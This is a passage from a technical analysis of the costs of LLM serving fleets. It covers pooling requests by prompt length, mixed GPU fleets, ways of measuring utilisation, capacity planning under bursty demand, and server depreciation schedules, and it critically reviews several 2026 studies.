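| LMSYS chatbot | 139 | 81 (42% fewer) | 59 (58% fewer) |
| Mostly agents | 2,397 | 2,266 (5% fewer) | 2,236 (7% fewer) |

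The large savings depend on an inefficient baseline. FleetOpt's single pool reserves room for 64,000 tokens in every slot, although 99% of the Azure requests need fewer than 7,500. When Chen and colleagues simulated the same Azure traffic with a single pool set up for 8,000 tokens, splitting it saved only 4%. Paged memory would narrow the gap further, because the space reserved for sixteen 64,000-token slots, about a million tokens, could hold about 660 Azure requests of average length.

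The 82% figure also depends on shortening some prompts by half or more. Chen and colleagues tested the shortening method on 300 prompts, and it removed an average of 15% of the tokens. They measured how closely the shortened text resembled the original, but not whether the model's answers were as good. The chip counts look too low, because 16 places of 20 gigabytes each need 320 gigabytes and the chip has only 80. FleetOpt probably counts a server of eight chips as one chip, which wouldn't change the percentages. FleetOpt checks its results only against its own simulator, which makes many of the same assumptions.

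A better reason to use separate pools is that they stop long requests from delaying short ones. In another simulation, 24 H100s served coding agents whose requests could each occupy a slot for minutes. Although the chips were about 30% busy, 1% of users waited more than 1.05 seconds for the first token, which missed the one-second target. Using two pools with a total of 25 chips cost 4% more, and 99% of short requests got their first token within 17 milliseconds.

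### Context length and tokens per watt

Long conversations also need more electricity per token. *The 1/W Law* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tokens an H100 generates per joule (one watt for one second) at different context window settings, with the chip handling as many requests at once as each setting allows.

| Context window | Conversations at once | Power | Tokens per joule |
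|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 256 | 593 W | 17.6 |
| 16,000 tokens | 64 | 557 W | 4.7 |
| 64,000 tokens | 16 | 435 W | 1.5 |
| 128,000 tokens | 8 | 369 W | 0.9 |

Sixteen conversations of 64,000 tokens each fill as much memory as 256 of 4,000, so a decode step takes about as long for either batch, but the batch of longer conversations produces a sixteenth as many tokens. Power falls by only about a quarter, so tokens per joule drop nearly twelvefold.

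The "law" in the title is that tokens per watt halve each time the window doubles. That holds well for short windows, but from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens the drop is only 41%, because the chip draws less power when it handles so few conversations. The power figures come from published measurements of the H100, but the throughput is calculated without prefill, which adds to the penalty for long prompts. Chen and colleagues cite the TokenPowerBench benchmark, which measured about three times as much energy per token on H100s when prompts grew from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens.

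On the Azure traffic, using two pools with shortened prompts raised tokens per watt 2.5-fold, while replacing the H100s with newer B200s raised them 1.75-fold. Chen and colleagues conclude that sorting requests matters more than buying new chips. But their baseline was again a single pool set up for 64,000 tokens, so an operator with paged memory or a shorter window would gain less from sorting. Sorting also can't remove the physical effect of conversations that actually are long, as they often are with agents.

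### Sharing chips among several models

Most large operators run several models, which compete for the same chips. Microsoft's Office 365 uses seven language models from three families, according to *Coral* (Mei, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The system the paper describes, also called Coral, chooses chips for all the models together. It can also split a single copy of a model across different chips, giving slower chips fewer layers.

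For example, Coral's cheapest way to run prefill for the 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model combined three servers with one L40S (a mid-priced Nvidia chip) each and three servers with two H100s each. It processed 526 tokens a second for each dollar of hourly cost, compared with 481 for the best arrangement of H100s alone. Mixing chips inside a copy also lets the operator add capacity in smaller steps, which reduces the rounding losses in the example with chips A and B.

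The number of possible combinations is enormous. Helix, an earlier system, took four hours to find a layout for one model on 24 servers. Coral works out the best layout for each small combination of chips in advance, then chooses among these layouts as demand and prices change. Choosing took less than a second in the smaller test and about ten seconds in the larger one.

| Test | Chips | Cost reduction compared with the better rival method |
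|---|---|---|
| Three small models, equal traffic | 20–40 real chips | 1.6-fold |
| Six models, equal traffic | 100–300 simulated chips | 2.7-fold |
| Six models, mostly large-model traffic | 100–300 simulated chips | 2.8-fold |
| Three small models, mostly the smallest | 20–40 simulated chips | about 10% |

The first result is the strongest evidence, because Mei and colleagues measured it on real chips. A 1.6-fold reduction lowers the bill by 38%. The method helps least in the last row, because the smallest model fits on one or two chips and there is little to gain from dividing it among different types.

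Coral helps most when chips are scarce. In one test on real hardware, it moved three L40S chips from the 14-billion-weight Phi-4 model to the larger Qwen3-32B and ran Phi-4 on cheaper chips instead. The two rival methods tried to use the L40S chips for every model, and no model got enough. Over the whole test, Coral produced 12% more tokens within the latency targets than the better rival.

### Choosing the model as well as the chip

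The operator can also send easy questions to a smaller model. *BOUTE* (Jiang, Fu and Yoneki, 2026) tested this on rented Nvidia chips with two Llama models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. A router estimates how hard each question is and sends it to one of the models. The BOUTE system chooses the router's settings and the chips together, because each affects the other.

One series of tests used grade-school maths problems, a budget of about $32 an hour and a minimum score of 90%. The table gives the time within which 95% of users received their full answer.

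| Arrangement | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Large model on 12 H100s | 25.6 s | 95.1% |
| Small model on 12 H100s | 7.4 s | 84.5% |
| Both models, 6 H100s each | 28.2 s | 90% |
| Small model on 4 H100s, large on 8 | 20.5 s | 90% |
| Small model on 6 RTX 5090s, large on 10 H100s | 17.1 s | 91.2% |

Sending 40% of the questions to the small model made the service slower at first, because the large model had only half the chips but still answered 60% of the questions. Moving two H100s to the large model fixed that. Six RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards, cost about as much to rent as two H100s. Running the small model on RTX 5090s therefore freed enough money to add two more H100s to the large model, which could then answer 70% of the questions.

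Most of the improvement came from choosing the model and dividing the chips well. In Jiang and colleagues' full tests, with a budget of $30 an hour, mixed chips raised throughput by an average of 14% on maths problems and 20% on conversations, compared with the same method on H100s alone. Those figures are the best guide to the gain from mixing chips. The larger gains over running only the 70-billion-weight model come partly from accepting a lower score.

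### Which chip should take prefill

Arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode, so an operator might buy a different chip for each phase. Studies disagree about which phase should get the cheaper chip, mainly because cheap chips have different weaknesses. The table shows each chip's arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations a second, and memory bandwidth, in terabytes a second, both divided by price. It uses Mei and colleagues' average rental prices, with the small L4 chip's price set at 1.

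| Chip | Relative price | Arithmetic for the price | Bandwidth for the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7.6 | 130 | 0.44 |
| A100 | 3.5 | 89 | 0.58 |
| L40S | 2.2 | 162 | 0.39 |
| L4 | 1.0 | 121 | 0.30 |

An operator with H100s and A100s should use the A100s for decode, because they offer more bandwidth per dollar than the H100s but less arithmetic. If the cheaper chip is an L40S instead, it should handle prefill, because it offers more arithmetic per dollar than the H100 but less bandwidth.

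Feng and colleagues simulated 1,024 chips running the 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model. They used two chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, the H800, which rented for $3.49 an hour, and the H20, which rented for $1.59. The H20 has far less arithmetic capacity than the H800 but slightly more memory bandwidth. Using H800s for prefill and H20s for decode, with half the chips in each phase, cost 27% less than using only H800s and reduced throughput by only about 3%. The mixed fleet therefore produced 1.33 times as many tokens per dollar.

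The simulator also split decode itself between two groups of chips. Using H20s for attention, which reads the KV cache, raised tokens per dollar by 12%. Using them for the other layers instead raised it by only 5%, because large batches keep the arithmetic circuits busy in those layers.

Chen and colleagues' simulator assigned A100s and H100s the opposite way from the table. Its cheapest fleet, with one A100 for prefill and three H100s for decode, cost $125,000 a year. A fleet with one H100 for prefill and six A100s for decode cost $151,000. The simulator's assumptions explain the conflict. It assumes that an H100 can hold twice as many conversations at once as an A100, although both have 80 gigabytes of memory, and can decode 2.5 times as many requests a second.

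The H100's bandwidth is only 1.64 times the A100's. If its decode speed were also 1.64 times the A100's, the fleet would need four H100s for decode instead of three. Those four would cost $141,000 a year, compared with $116,000 for six A100s. I would therefore trust the table over the simulator for this pair of chips.

Latency targets can matter more than value for money. In another simulation, Coral used A100s for prefill and a mix of L4s and older T4s for decode, even though the L4 offers more arithmetic per dollar than the A100. This was probably because prefill had to finish in about two seconds, while decode could take 730 milliseconds per token, a target that weaker chips can meet.

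### Pooling cheaper accelerators

Cheap chips often have too little memory for a large model, so several must split the model between them and exchange data at every layer. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (Jiang, Glušac and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fast links between chips make this worthwhile. It compares a Galaxy, a Tenstorrent machine with 32 small chips, with a server of eight Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Each system used only one type of chip, so the study is about which chips to buy for a pool rather than how to divide work within a mixed fleet.

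With an 8-billion-weight model at 8 bits, one Tenstorrent chip produced about half as many tokens per dollar as one Nvidia GPU. When eight chips shared one copy of the model, they produced 1.54 times as many tokens per dollar as eight GPUs sharing a copy. Sharing the weights left the chips more memory for conversations, and exchanging data took only 6.5% of each decode step. Across three models and prompts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, the whole Tenstorrent Galaxy server produced 1.07 to 2.24 times as many tokens per dollar as the Nvidia server.

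When Jiang and colleagues slowed the exchanges to imitate ordinary network links, throughput fell by 24–67%, and the Galaxy lost its advantage in every test. An operator therefore can't replace expensive chips with many cheap ones unless it also pays for fast connections between them.

The study measured throughput on real machines and counted purchase prices plus three years of electricity, which reflects an owner's costs better than rental prices do. But its Nvidia server cost $28,137 per GPU, over three times the $8,565 that the card alone costs. If the server cost half as much, the Galaxy would keep its lead only in some tests with the largest model. The study also didn't test H100s or B200s, which have much faster links than the RTX PRO 6000, and one of its authors works for Tenstorrent.

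### How a cheap assignment fails

The cheapest mix of chips can miss its latency target. Chen and colleagues simulated chatbot traffic with prompts of up to 65,000 tokens and a half-second limit on the time to the first token. The pool for short prompts used A10Gs, small, cheap Nvidia chips.

| Short pool | Long pool | Cost per year | Slowest 1% of long requests wait at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | A100 | $155,000 | 2.8 s |
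| A10G | H100 | $141,000 | 0.2 s |
| A10G | A100 | $132,000 | 2.8 s |

The last fleet costs 15% less than the first but is far too slow. More A100s wouldn't help, because the delay comes from the time each chip takes to process a long prompt, not from a queue. These figures are rough. A 70-billion-weight model doesn't fit on a 24-gigabyte A10G, even at 4 bits per weight, so each "chip" must stand for part of a larger group. In another of the paper's tests, eight A100s meet the half-second limit on the same chatbot traffic.

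An operator can also put too few chips on one phase. When Feng and colleagues used a quarter of the chips for prefill and gave the rest of the work to H20s, the fleet produced 1.65 times as many tokens per dollar as the all-H800 fleet. But prompts queued for the small prefill group, so the first tokens arrived too late.

Moving the KV cache between chips causes another delay. Yu (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference via Cross-Tier GPU Heterogeneity*, calculates that a 7-billion-weight model needs about 350 megabytes of cache for 704 tokens. An ordinary connection inside a server carries that in 14 milliseconds. Between servers of cheap cards, each card may get about 3 gigabytes a second, and at that speed the transfer takes 117 milliseconds. Over the same connection, the cache for a 100,000-token conversation would take over five seconds at 160 kilobytes per token, and more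 than two seconds at DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token.

For models that read images, Yu avoids the transfer by using consumer cards only to convert each image into a 4.5-megabyte form that the language model can read. A $38,000 mix of cards produced 37% more tokens per dollar than a $64,000 server of A100s. The method doesn't help with text.

Specialised fleets also cope less well with changes in demand. In the example with chips A and B, suppose traffic shifts from 120 short and 20 long requests a second to 60 short and 30 long. The $40 fleet of ten A chips can still serve every request, with one chip to spare. In the $36 fleet, the four A chips handle 20 long requests and the five B chips no longer needed for short requests handle 5 more, leaving 5 a second unserved. The operator could keep spare A chips for such cases, but they would reduce the $4 saving.

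### When the operator owns the chips

Most of the cost results here depend on rental prices; only Yu's study and the Tenstorrent comparison used purchase prices. Rental prices vary enough to change the conclusions. The H100 costs 1.8 times as much as the A100 in Chen and colleagues' simulator and 2.2 times as much in Mei and colleagues' averages. At the higher ratio, three H100s for decode would cost more than six A100s, even if the simulator were right about their speed. A hyperscaler's own costs have different ratios because they exclude the cloud's profit and, for chips it designs, Nvidia's profit.

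Once a company has bought its chips, an idle one costs almost as much as a busy one, so the useful measure is how much work the existing chips can do. Suppose an operator owns ten A chips and ten B chips, and receives six short requests for every long one. If both types of chip get the same mix of requests, the fleet serves 160 short and about 27 long requests a second. If the B chips take only short requests and the A chips take everything else, the fleet serves 192 short and 32 long requests a second, which is 20% more work from the same chips, regardless of what either type cost.

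This part of the research is the most likely to carry over to a hyperscaler with unmet demand. Gains from rounding are less likely to carry over, because a fleet of thousands of chips can already add capacity in small steps. If power is scarcer than money, the operator can limit total power and look for the assignment that serves the most requests.

All the mixed fleets in these studies consist of Nvidia chips. A hyperscaler that ran prefill on Nvidia GPUs and decode on TPUs, for example, would also have to convert the KV cache between two software systems and check that the answers didn't get worse. It could avoid much of that work by giving each make of chip whole requests or separate models, and it would still benefit from matching chips to prompt length and model size.

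## Keeping the fleet busy

Matching requests to the right chips saves little if the chips sit idle for much of the day. Operators therefore aim for high utilisation, but the term has several definitions, and the same fleet can score 95% by one and 30% by another.

### What "utilisation" measures

Suppose an operator owns 10,000 chips. On average, 9,700 are installed and have power, and customers or internal teams hold 9,500 of those. Some users keep chips in reserve and some jobs are still starting up, so only 6,000 chips are running anything. Because their batches are small, these chips process only 55% of the tokens they could within the latency target, which equals the output of 3,300 fully loaded chips. About a tenth of those tokens arrive too late, so the goodput equals that of about 3,000 fully loaded chips. Decode mostly waits for memory, so even a fully loaded chip in this fleet uses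 only 40% of its arithmetic capacity.

| Measure | Equivalent number of chips | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Installed and powered | 9,700 | 97% |
| Allocated to a user | 9,500 | 95% |
| Active | 6,000 | 60% |
| Goodput, as a share of the most the fleet could deliver on time | 3,000 | 30% |
| Arithmetic used, as a share of the maximum | 1,320 | 13% |

Goodput determines the cost of a useful token. On the earlier example's $2-an-hour chip, a million tokens cost 11 cents at full load. At 30% they cost 37 cents, but using the 95% allocation figure in the formula would give 12 cents. Allocation matters more to a cloud company that rents out chips by the hour, because customers pay even when the chips are idle. Such a company can accurately report that its fleet is fully rented while many of its customers' chips do no work.

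A chip that counts as active may also be doing little useful work. An H100 multiplies 16-bit numbers in blocks of 64 rows, and in decode each user's token fills one row. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) served 32 users at once on one H100. A standard counter showed the chip 72% busy during the main multiplications, although half of each block was empty. Another 32 users could have filled the empty rows without adding blocks, though their KV caches would have needed memory and bandwidth. With one to eight users, the same counter showed 6.5–12.7% in decode, compared with 73–97% when the chip processed whole prompts.

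Allocated chips don't always become active, either. In 2026 Alibaba released 185 days of records from 155,410 GPUs. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the fleet. In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) found that 52.7% of the 40 million job records they examined were for jobs whose software never became ready to run, even though the machines had enough GPUs. This figure counts a one-minute failed start the same as a month-long job, so it doesn't measure how much of the fleet's time was wasted. In a simulated replay, jobs that never became ready held 44% of the GPUs. Giving priority to the jobs most likely to start cut this to 27%.

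*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google scores its TPU fleet by multiplying three measures. The first is the share of the fleet's time in which jobs have all the chips they need. The second is the share of that time in which jobs make progress that they don't later lose. The third is the ideal running time divided by the actual running time. The first measure is above 95% for jobs of every size. Google published only relative changes for the other two, but if they were 80% and 40%, the score would be about 30%. The ideal time accounts only for arithmetic, so a decode service limited by memory bandwidth would score low even if Google ran it well.

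### Why a fleet serving live users can't run at 100%

Users send requests at irregular times, and a request that arrives when every chip is full has to wait. For a machine that handles one job at a time, with random arrivals and job lengths, a standard formula gives the average wait as the average job length × u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of time the machine is busy. The table uses jobs that take ten seconds on average.

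| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 seconds |
| 80% | 40 seconds |
| 90% | 90 seconds |
| 95% | 190 seconds |
| 99% | 990 seconds |

Raising utilization from 50% to 80% adds half a minute to the wait, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds more than 13 minutes. At 99%, the machine can work only 1% faster than jobs arrive, so it clears the backlog from a burst very slowly. Real waits are much shorter because an accelerator serves many users at once and a fleet has many accelerators, but they also climb steeply near full load.

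### The square-root rule

Large fleets can run closer to full load than small ones because random ups and downs in demand partly cancel out. Suppose a million people each independently need a chip for one ten-thousandth of the time. On average, 100 chips are in use. The variance of that number is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999, or almost exactly 100, so the standard deviation is about 10. In general, if the average load is R chips, the number in use typically differs from R by about √R.

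An operator covers most of these swings by adding a few standard deviations of spare capacity, for a total of R + β√R chips. The operator chooses β based on how rarely users should have to wait.

| Average load | Chips needed with β = 2 | Share busy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 25 | 35 | 71% |
| 100 | 120 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 98% |

In the fleets of 120 and 10,200 chips, only about 3% of requests have to wait. The load in the last row is a hundred times that in the row above but needs only ten times as many spare chips.

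Chen and colleagues' simulator shows the same effect. When traffic on a fleet of H100s grew 16-fold, from 25 to 400 requests a second, the fleet had to grow only 5.75-fold, from 4 chips to 23. Most of the benefit came in the first fourfold increase in traffic, which took the fleet from 4 chips to 7. The second took it from 7 to 23, which is close to proportional to the growth in traffic.

Chen and colleagues also cap utilisation at 85% when they size a pool. By the square-root rule with β = 2, that cap is about right for a pool of 150 chips. A pool of 20 would need a lower cap, and a pool of 10,000 would waste over a tenth of its capacity at 85%.

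Dividing a fleet reduces the advantage of size. A load that keeps 10,000 chips busy needs 10,200 chips in a single pool. If the operator splits that load evenly into 100 pools, for different models, regions or makes of chip, each pool needs 120 chips, or 12,000 in total. The specialised pools described in the previous section therefore have to save more than the extra spare chips cost.

### Where the rule breaks down

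The rule relies on two assumptions that aren't quite true: that requests arrive independently, and that any free chip can serve any request. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) found that sending related requests to the same server, where they could reuse its KV cache, saved more prefill but spread the load less evenly.

Shared swings in demand matter more than independent ones because adding customers doesn't average them out. People work at the same hours, react to the same news and try new models on the day they come out. Suppose these shared swings have a standard deviation of 10% of demand. At a load of 10,000 chips, that is 1,000 chips, compared with only 100 for the independent swings, and the two combine to about 1,005. With β = 2, the fleet needs 12,010 chips and is 83% busy, instead of 98% without the shared swings. A fleet with a load of 100 chips drops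 only from 83% to 78%.

Alibaba's records show that shared swings are large in practice. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, estimated each GPU cluster's electricity use from how its GPUs were used. After removing slow trends, Li found that the fleet's total power use varied 1.76 times as much as it would have if the clusters had varied independently. Daily and weekly cycles and changes in capacity explained only about a third of the excess variance, and Li couldn't identify the cause of the rest. The records cover training as well as inference, so they don't measure shared swings in user requests alone.

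Demand also follows a daily cycle. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, found the fewest requests between 6 and 8 in the morning and the most between 3 and 4 in the afternoon. The size of the swing depends on the service. *Scalable Joint Resource Allocation for SLO-Constrained LLM Inference in Heterogeneous GPU Clouds* (2026) used records of coding requests on Microsoft's Azure, where peak demand was 10 times the trough on one day in May 2024 and 15.6 times on the next.

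An operator can still apply the square-root rule to each hour separately, but it has to own enough chips for the busiest hour. If the load averages 10,000 chips in that hour and 6,000 over the whole day, the operator needs 10,200 chips, and live users keep only 59% of them busy on average. To use the rest, the operator has to find work that can wait.

### Filling the quiet hours

The simplest option is to sell batch processing, such as summarising a company's archive by the next morning, at a discount. In the earlier estimate for Nvidia's Rubin chips, a chip-hour costs $4.98, but only the 58 cents for electricity depends on whether the chip is working. An operator that sells an otherwise idle hour at half its full cost, $2.49, is $1.91 better off. The operator can also process these requests in large batches, because customers aren't waiting for an immediate reply. The risk is that customers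 who would have paid the full price switch to the discounted service.

Interruptible rentals let a customer use spare chips cheaply until the operator needs them back. This suits jobs made up of many separate requests, since an interruption loses them only the requests in progress. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) reports that such an approach cut running time by 98.1%, though much of that presumably came from using more chips. An interrupted training job loses all its work since the last save. If it saves once an hour and the operator interrupts it every ten hours, it loses half an hour each time on average, or 5% of its work, plus the time to restart.

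Operators therefore choose carefully which jobs to interrupt. Wongpanich and colleagues report that Google's scheduler tends to interrupt medium-sized jobs, because the largest take too long to restart and the smallest usually finish soon. Google may also leave some machines underused on purpose so that urgent jobs can start quickly.

Operators can also fill spare hours with their own training and research. DeepSeek moved spare servers to this work at night, which freed an average of about 51 servers (410 chips) out of the 278 it needed at its daily peak. Generating synthetic data suits these hours better than a large training run because it consists of separate requests that can stop and start at any time. On its January 2026 call, Microsoft named synthetic data as one of the first uses of its Maia 200 chips, though it didn't say this work would run at night.

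An operator also needs enough flexible work. Li estimated that low-priority jobs, which Alibaba can interrupt, used about 20% of the power that went to computing jobs. Alibaba had almost no other work waiting to start. High-priority training and batch jobs that had waited at least an hour would have used an average of 0.008 megawatts, compared with 9.61 megawatts for all high-priority training and batch jobs. An operator that starts every job immediately has no waiting jobs to run at night, so it would have to persuade users to accept later start times, for example by charging less.

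Li estimated that the power use of Alibaba's fleet varied by only about 6% between the highest and lowest hours of a typical day. Li had no meter readings and assumed that a GPU serving live users draws at least 43% of its rated power, even when its measured activity is low. A large fall in requests would therefore barely change the estimate, so steady power use is weak evidence that the fleet does as much useful work at night as during the day.

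### Moving capacity between uses and regions

A fungible fleet gives an operator more ways to use an idle chip. Microsoft said in January 2026 that greater efficiency had let it move some capacity to Azure customers, who used it within the same quarter. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said new GPUs go first to meet growing use of the company's own Copilot products, then to research and development, and the rest go to Azure customers. If all the GPUs installed in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure, its growth would have been over 40% instead of 39%.

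Moving capacity this way raises utilisation only if the chips would otherwise have been idle. When every product needs more chips, the operator is only choosing which product gets them. The main benefit comes when demand for one product falls, because another can use its chips without waiting for new ones.

Contracts limit these moves. Hood said some of Microsoft's largest customers had bought GPU capacity for the chips' entire useful life. This protects Microsoft against falling demand, but if such a customer's chips are idle at night, Microsoft can't necessarily give them to someone else. The customer has more reason than Microsoft to fill those hours, since it has already agreed to pay for them.

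Routing requests to another part of the world could remove much of the daily peak. Suppose two regions on opposite sides of the globe each need 100 chips by day and 20 at night. If each region has its own chips, they need 200 in total, which are busy 60% of the time on average. If they share, 120 chips could serve both and would almost always be busy. The distance adds little delay. Light in a fibre covers 10,000 kilometres in about 50 milliseconds, so a round trip takes about a tenth of a second, much less than users often wait for the first token.

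Nixon and colleagues studied a year of traffic on Chutes, a platform that hosts thousands of models, and found that requests still peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings, UTC. Some customers also require their data to stay in one country, which is partly why Microsoft is building data centres in more countries. If a conversation moves to another region, its KV cache has to move too, or the new chip has to process the whole conversation again.

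### Many rarely used models on one chip

A platform that offers thousands of models wastes chips in another way, because most of the models receive very few requests. *Aegaeon* (2025), by Xiang, Li and colleagues at Peking University and Alibaba, examines 779 models running on about 30,000 of Alibaba's GPUs. It reports that 94% of the models received only 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of the GPUs.

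A system that loads models on demand but switches only after finishing an answer still needs about one chip for every two models, because answers take a long time to write. A typical model in the study received a request every 27 seconds on average and needed about 17 seconds to answer it. If requests arrive at random, the chance that a model is busy at any moment is 1 − e^(−0.037 × 16.79), or 47%. Out of 100 such models, about 47 are busy at once and need a chip each, even though all 100 together receive fewer than four requests a second.

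The Aegaeon system can switch a chip to another model in the middle of an answer. Suppose a chip produces a token every 25 milliseconds, but the operator has promised users one every 100. After a second, the chip has produced 40 tokens, enough for four seconds at the promised rate, so it can spend up to three seconds on other models, including the time to switch. Switching originally took tens of seconds, because the software had to restart, load the new weights and move the KV caches. Xiang and colleagues cut the switching time by up to 97%, to less than a second, by reusing parts of the software and loading weights in advance.

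Alibaba tried Aegaeon on part of its model marketplace for over three months, and the number of GPUs needed for 47 models fell 82%, from 1,192 to 213. The test used H20 chips and models with up to 72 billion weights. Xiang and colleagues saw no missed latency targets during the 70 hours for which they report utilisation.

However, the old arrangement had a lot of spare capacity. The 28 smaller models each run on one chip and the 19 larger ones on four, so one copy of every model needs 104 chips. Alibaba used more than 11 times that number before the test and about twice that number afterwards. It could probably have saved many chips just by keeping fewer copies, without switching models in the middle of answers.

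The rise in utilisation also doesn't fully explain the saving in chips. Average GPU utilisation rose from between 13% and 34%, depending on the model, to 48%. That is at most a 3.6-fold increase, while the number of chips fell by a factor of 5.6. Traffic may have changed, or the measure may count a chip as equally busy whether it is processing small or large batches.

Controlled tests on 16 H800s are better evidence for the method itself. When each model received one request every ten seconds, Aegaeon served up to 70 models, about twice as many as a system that switched only between answers. Xiang and colleagues report this as seven models per GPU, counting only the ten GPUs that handled decode. The figure is 4.4 if the six that handled prefill are included.

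The method depends on users being willing to wait. The tests usually allowed 10 seconds for the first token and 100 milliseconds for each later one. When those limits were cut to 2 seconds and 20 milliseconds, Aegaeon did no better than MuxServe, an older system that permanently keeps two models on each chip. Even if Alibaba achieved the 82% reduction on all the GPUs serving rarely used models, it would free only about 15% of the 30,000 in the whole fleet. *Prism*, by Yu, Qiao and colleagues, describes a system that addresses the same problem by adjusting how much of a chip's memory each model gets.

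### Time lost before and during service

A chip starts costing money before it serves anyone. Microsoft said on the July 2026 call that it had cut "dock-to-live" time for new GPUs, from delivery to first use, by nearly 50% over the previous year in its largest regions, but it didn't give the number of days. In the earlier estimate, a Rubin GPU's share of the computing equipment costs about $3.64 an hour, including interest. If the chip becomes outdated on the same date no matter when it enters service, each day of waiting wastes about $87. A 30-day delay for 10,000 chips therefore wastes about $26 million.

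Faster installation matters most when a fleet is growing quickly. Microsoft plans to roughly double its capacity in two years. At that rate, starting every chip 30 days earlier would put about 3% more chips in service at any given time. Microsoft said customers quickly bought the capacity it delivered early.

Some chips sit idle because their site is short of power. Nvidia says that up to 40% of the power at a gigawatt-scale site can be lost before it reaches the computers. By Nvidia's figures, a site with its Blackwell chips draws 1.25 watts for every watt that reaches the computers, so cooling and other overheads take 20% of the site's power. Nvidia attributes other losses to owners who reserve more power than their equipment uses.

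Nvidia sells software that runs chips at their most efficient speed, and says this lets a site run up to 30% more GPUs on the same power. With 30% more chips, each producing 90% as many tokens as before, the site would produce 17% more tokens. This makes sense when power is scarcer than chips, but it raises the equipment cost per token.

Chips also fail in service. Chen and colleagues assume that 98.7% of servers are working at any time, allowing for serious faults that take about 48 hours to repair. This implies that each server fails about once every five months. To keep 1,000 servers running, an operator would need 1,014. They also cite a rule that adds 5%, or about 50 servers, to allow for several failing at once.

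The effect of a failure depends on the job. If a model fits on one server and that server fails, the rest of the fleet can take over its requests. DeepSeek's decode groups use 18 servers each, so at this failure rate a group would lose a server every eight or nine days. A training run on 10,000 chips, with eight to a server, would have a failure about every three hours, and each failure can stop the whole run. If the run saved its progress once an hour, failures would wipe out about 17% of the work. Saving every ten minutes would reduce that to about 3%, not counting the time to save and restart.

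### What operators have published

The available figures for real fleets vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. Zhang and Liao cite the two broadest surveys. *Harvest* (2026), a paper on using spare GPU memory, collects figures for memory use, which depends more on the size of models and caches than on how hard the chips are working.

| Fleet | What the figure measures | Figure |
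|---|---|---|
| More than 23,000 clusters, mostly at ordinary companies | GPU utilisation | 5% |
| Alibaba, SenseTime, Microsoft and others | GPU utilisation | 25–50% |
| Google's TPUs for internal work | Time with all the necessary chips available | over 95% |
| Alibaba's 47 models with Aegaeon | GPU utilisation | 48% |
| ByteDance | GPU memory in use | 42%, later 48% |

The first row is weak evidence about hyperscalers, since a small company may rent a GPU and use it for an hour a day. None of these figures measures goodput for a whole fleet, and none comes with the speed per user or latency target needed to convert it into a cost per token.

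Public records of requests have improved more than records of chips. Earlier collections were often short or covered only a few models. One widely used set from Mooncake, another serving system, covers a single hour. Nixon and colleagues released a year of records from Chutes, covering 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models, with the time, length and delay of each. But Chutes is a small platform. It averaged about 105 billion tokens a day, roughly a seventh of what DeepSeek processed on the day it described in 2025. The records also don't show how busy the chips were.

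Alibaba's records are the most detailed for a large fleet. They list each job's type and priority, and how many GPUs it held and used each hour. They don't include power readings or tokens, and the hourly averages hide short bursts that make users wait. Hyperscalers have commercial reasons to keep this data private, since customers could use it to estimate costs and negotiate lower prices.

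## Deciding when to replace old chips

Running a chip makes sense only while nothing better could use its power and space. A chip's physical life is how long it can work, with repairs. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase price in its accounts. Its economic life is how long the owner makes more money by running it than by switching it off or replacing it.

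A chip's accounting life and its actual time in service can differ by years. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and on Microsoft's October 2025 call, Nadella said the company's software improvements were helping A100s as well as the newest chips. A100s were therefore still in use more than five years after launch, longer than the period over which some companies depreciate their servers.

### Accounting life

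Companies usually depreciate servers in equal yearly amounts. The Alphabet and Microsoft figures below come from their annual reports for 2023, and the others from reports for 2025.

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for the rest | Cut from 6 to 5 for some in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from 5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 in January 2023 |
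| Microsoft | 6 years | Raised from 4 in July 2022 |

Amazon shortened its depreciation period for servers in the same month that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and report that it added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025. Meta's change reduced its depreciation that year by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs, which extracts figures from company filings. All these periods cover ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so they are weak evidence of how long the chips last.

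Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers. Depreciating them over four years instead of six raises its yearly depreciation from $10 billion to $15 billion, or 50%, but doesn't change the total or require any extra cash. The increase is larger if the company shortens the schedule for servers it already owns. After two years on the six-year schedule, it still has $40 billion to depreciate. If it then switches to four years in total, it must record that amount over the next two years, so its yearly depreciation doubles to $20 billion.

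The four companies in the table made capital investments of over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft said in October 2025 that roughly half of its spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and CPUs. If that share applies to all four companies, the short-lived equipment they bought in that one quarter adds $17.5 billion a year to their costs when spread over six years, or about $26 billion a year when spread over four.

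Equipment can also stop being worth keeping before its accounting life ends. The newsletter Deep Quarry reported that Amazon retired some equipment early and recorded $920 million of extra depreciation for it in the last quarter of 2024.

### The replacement rule when power is plentiful

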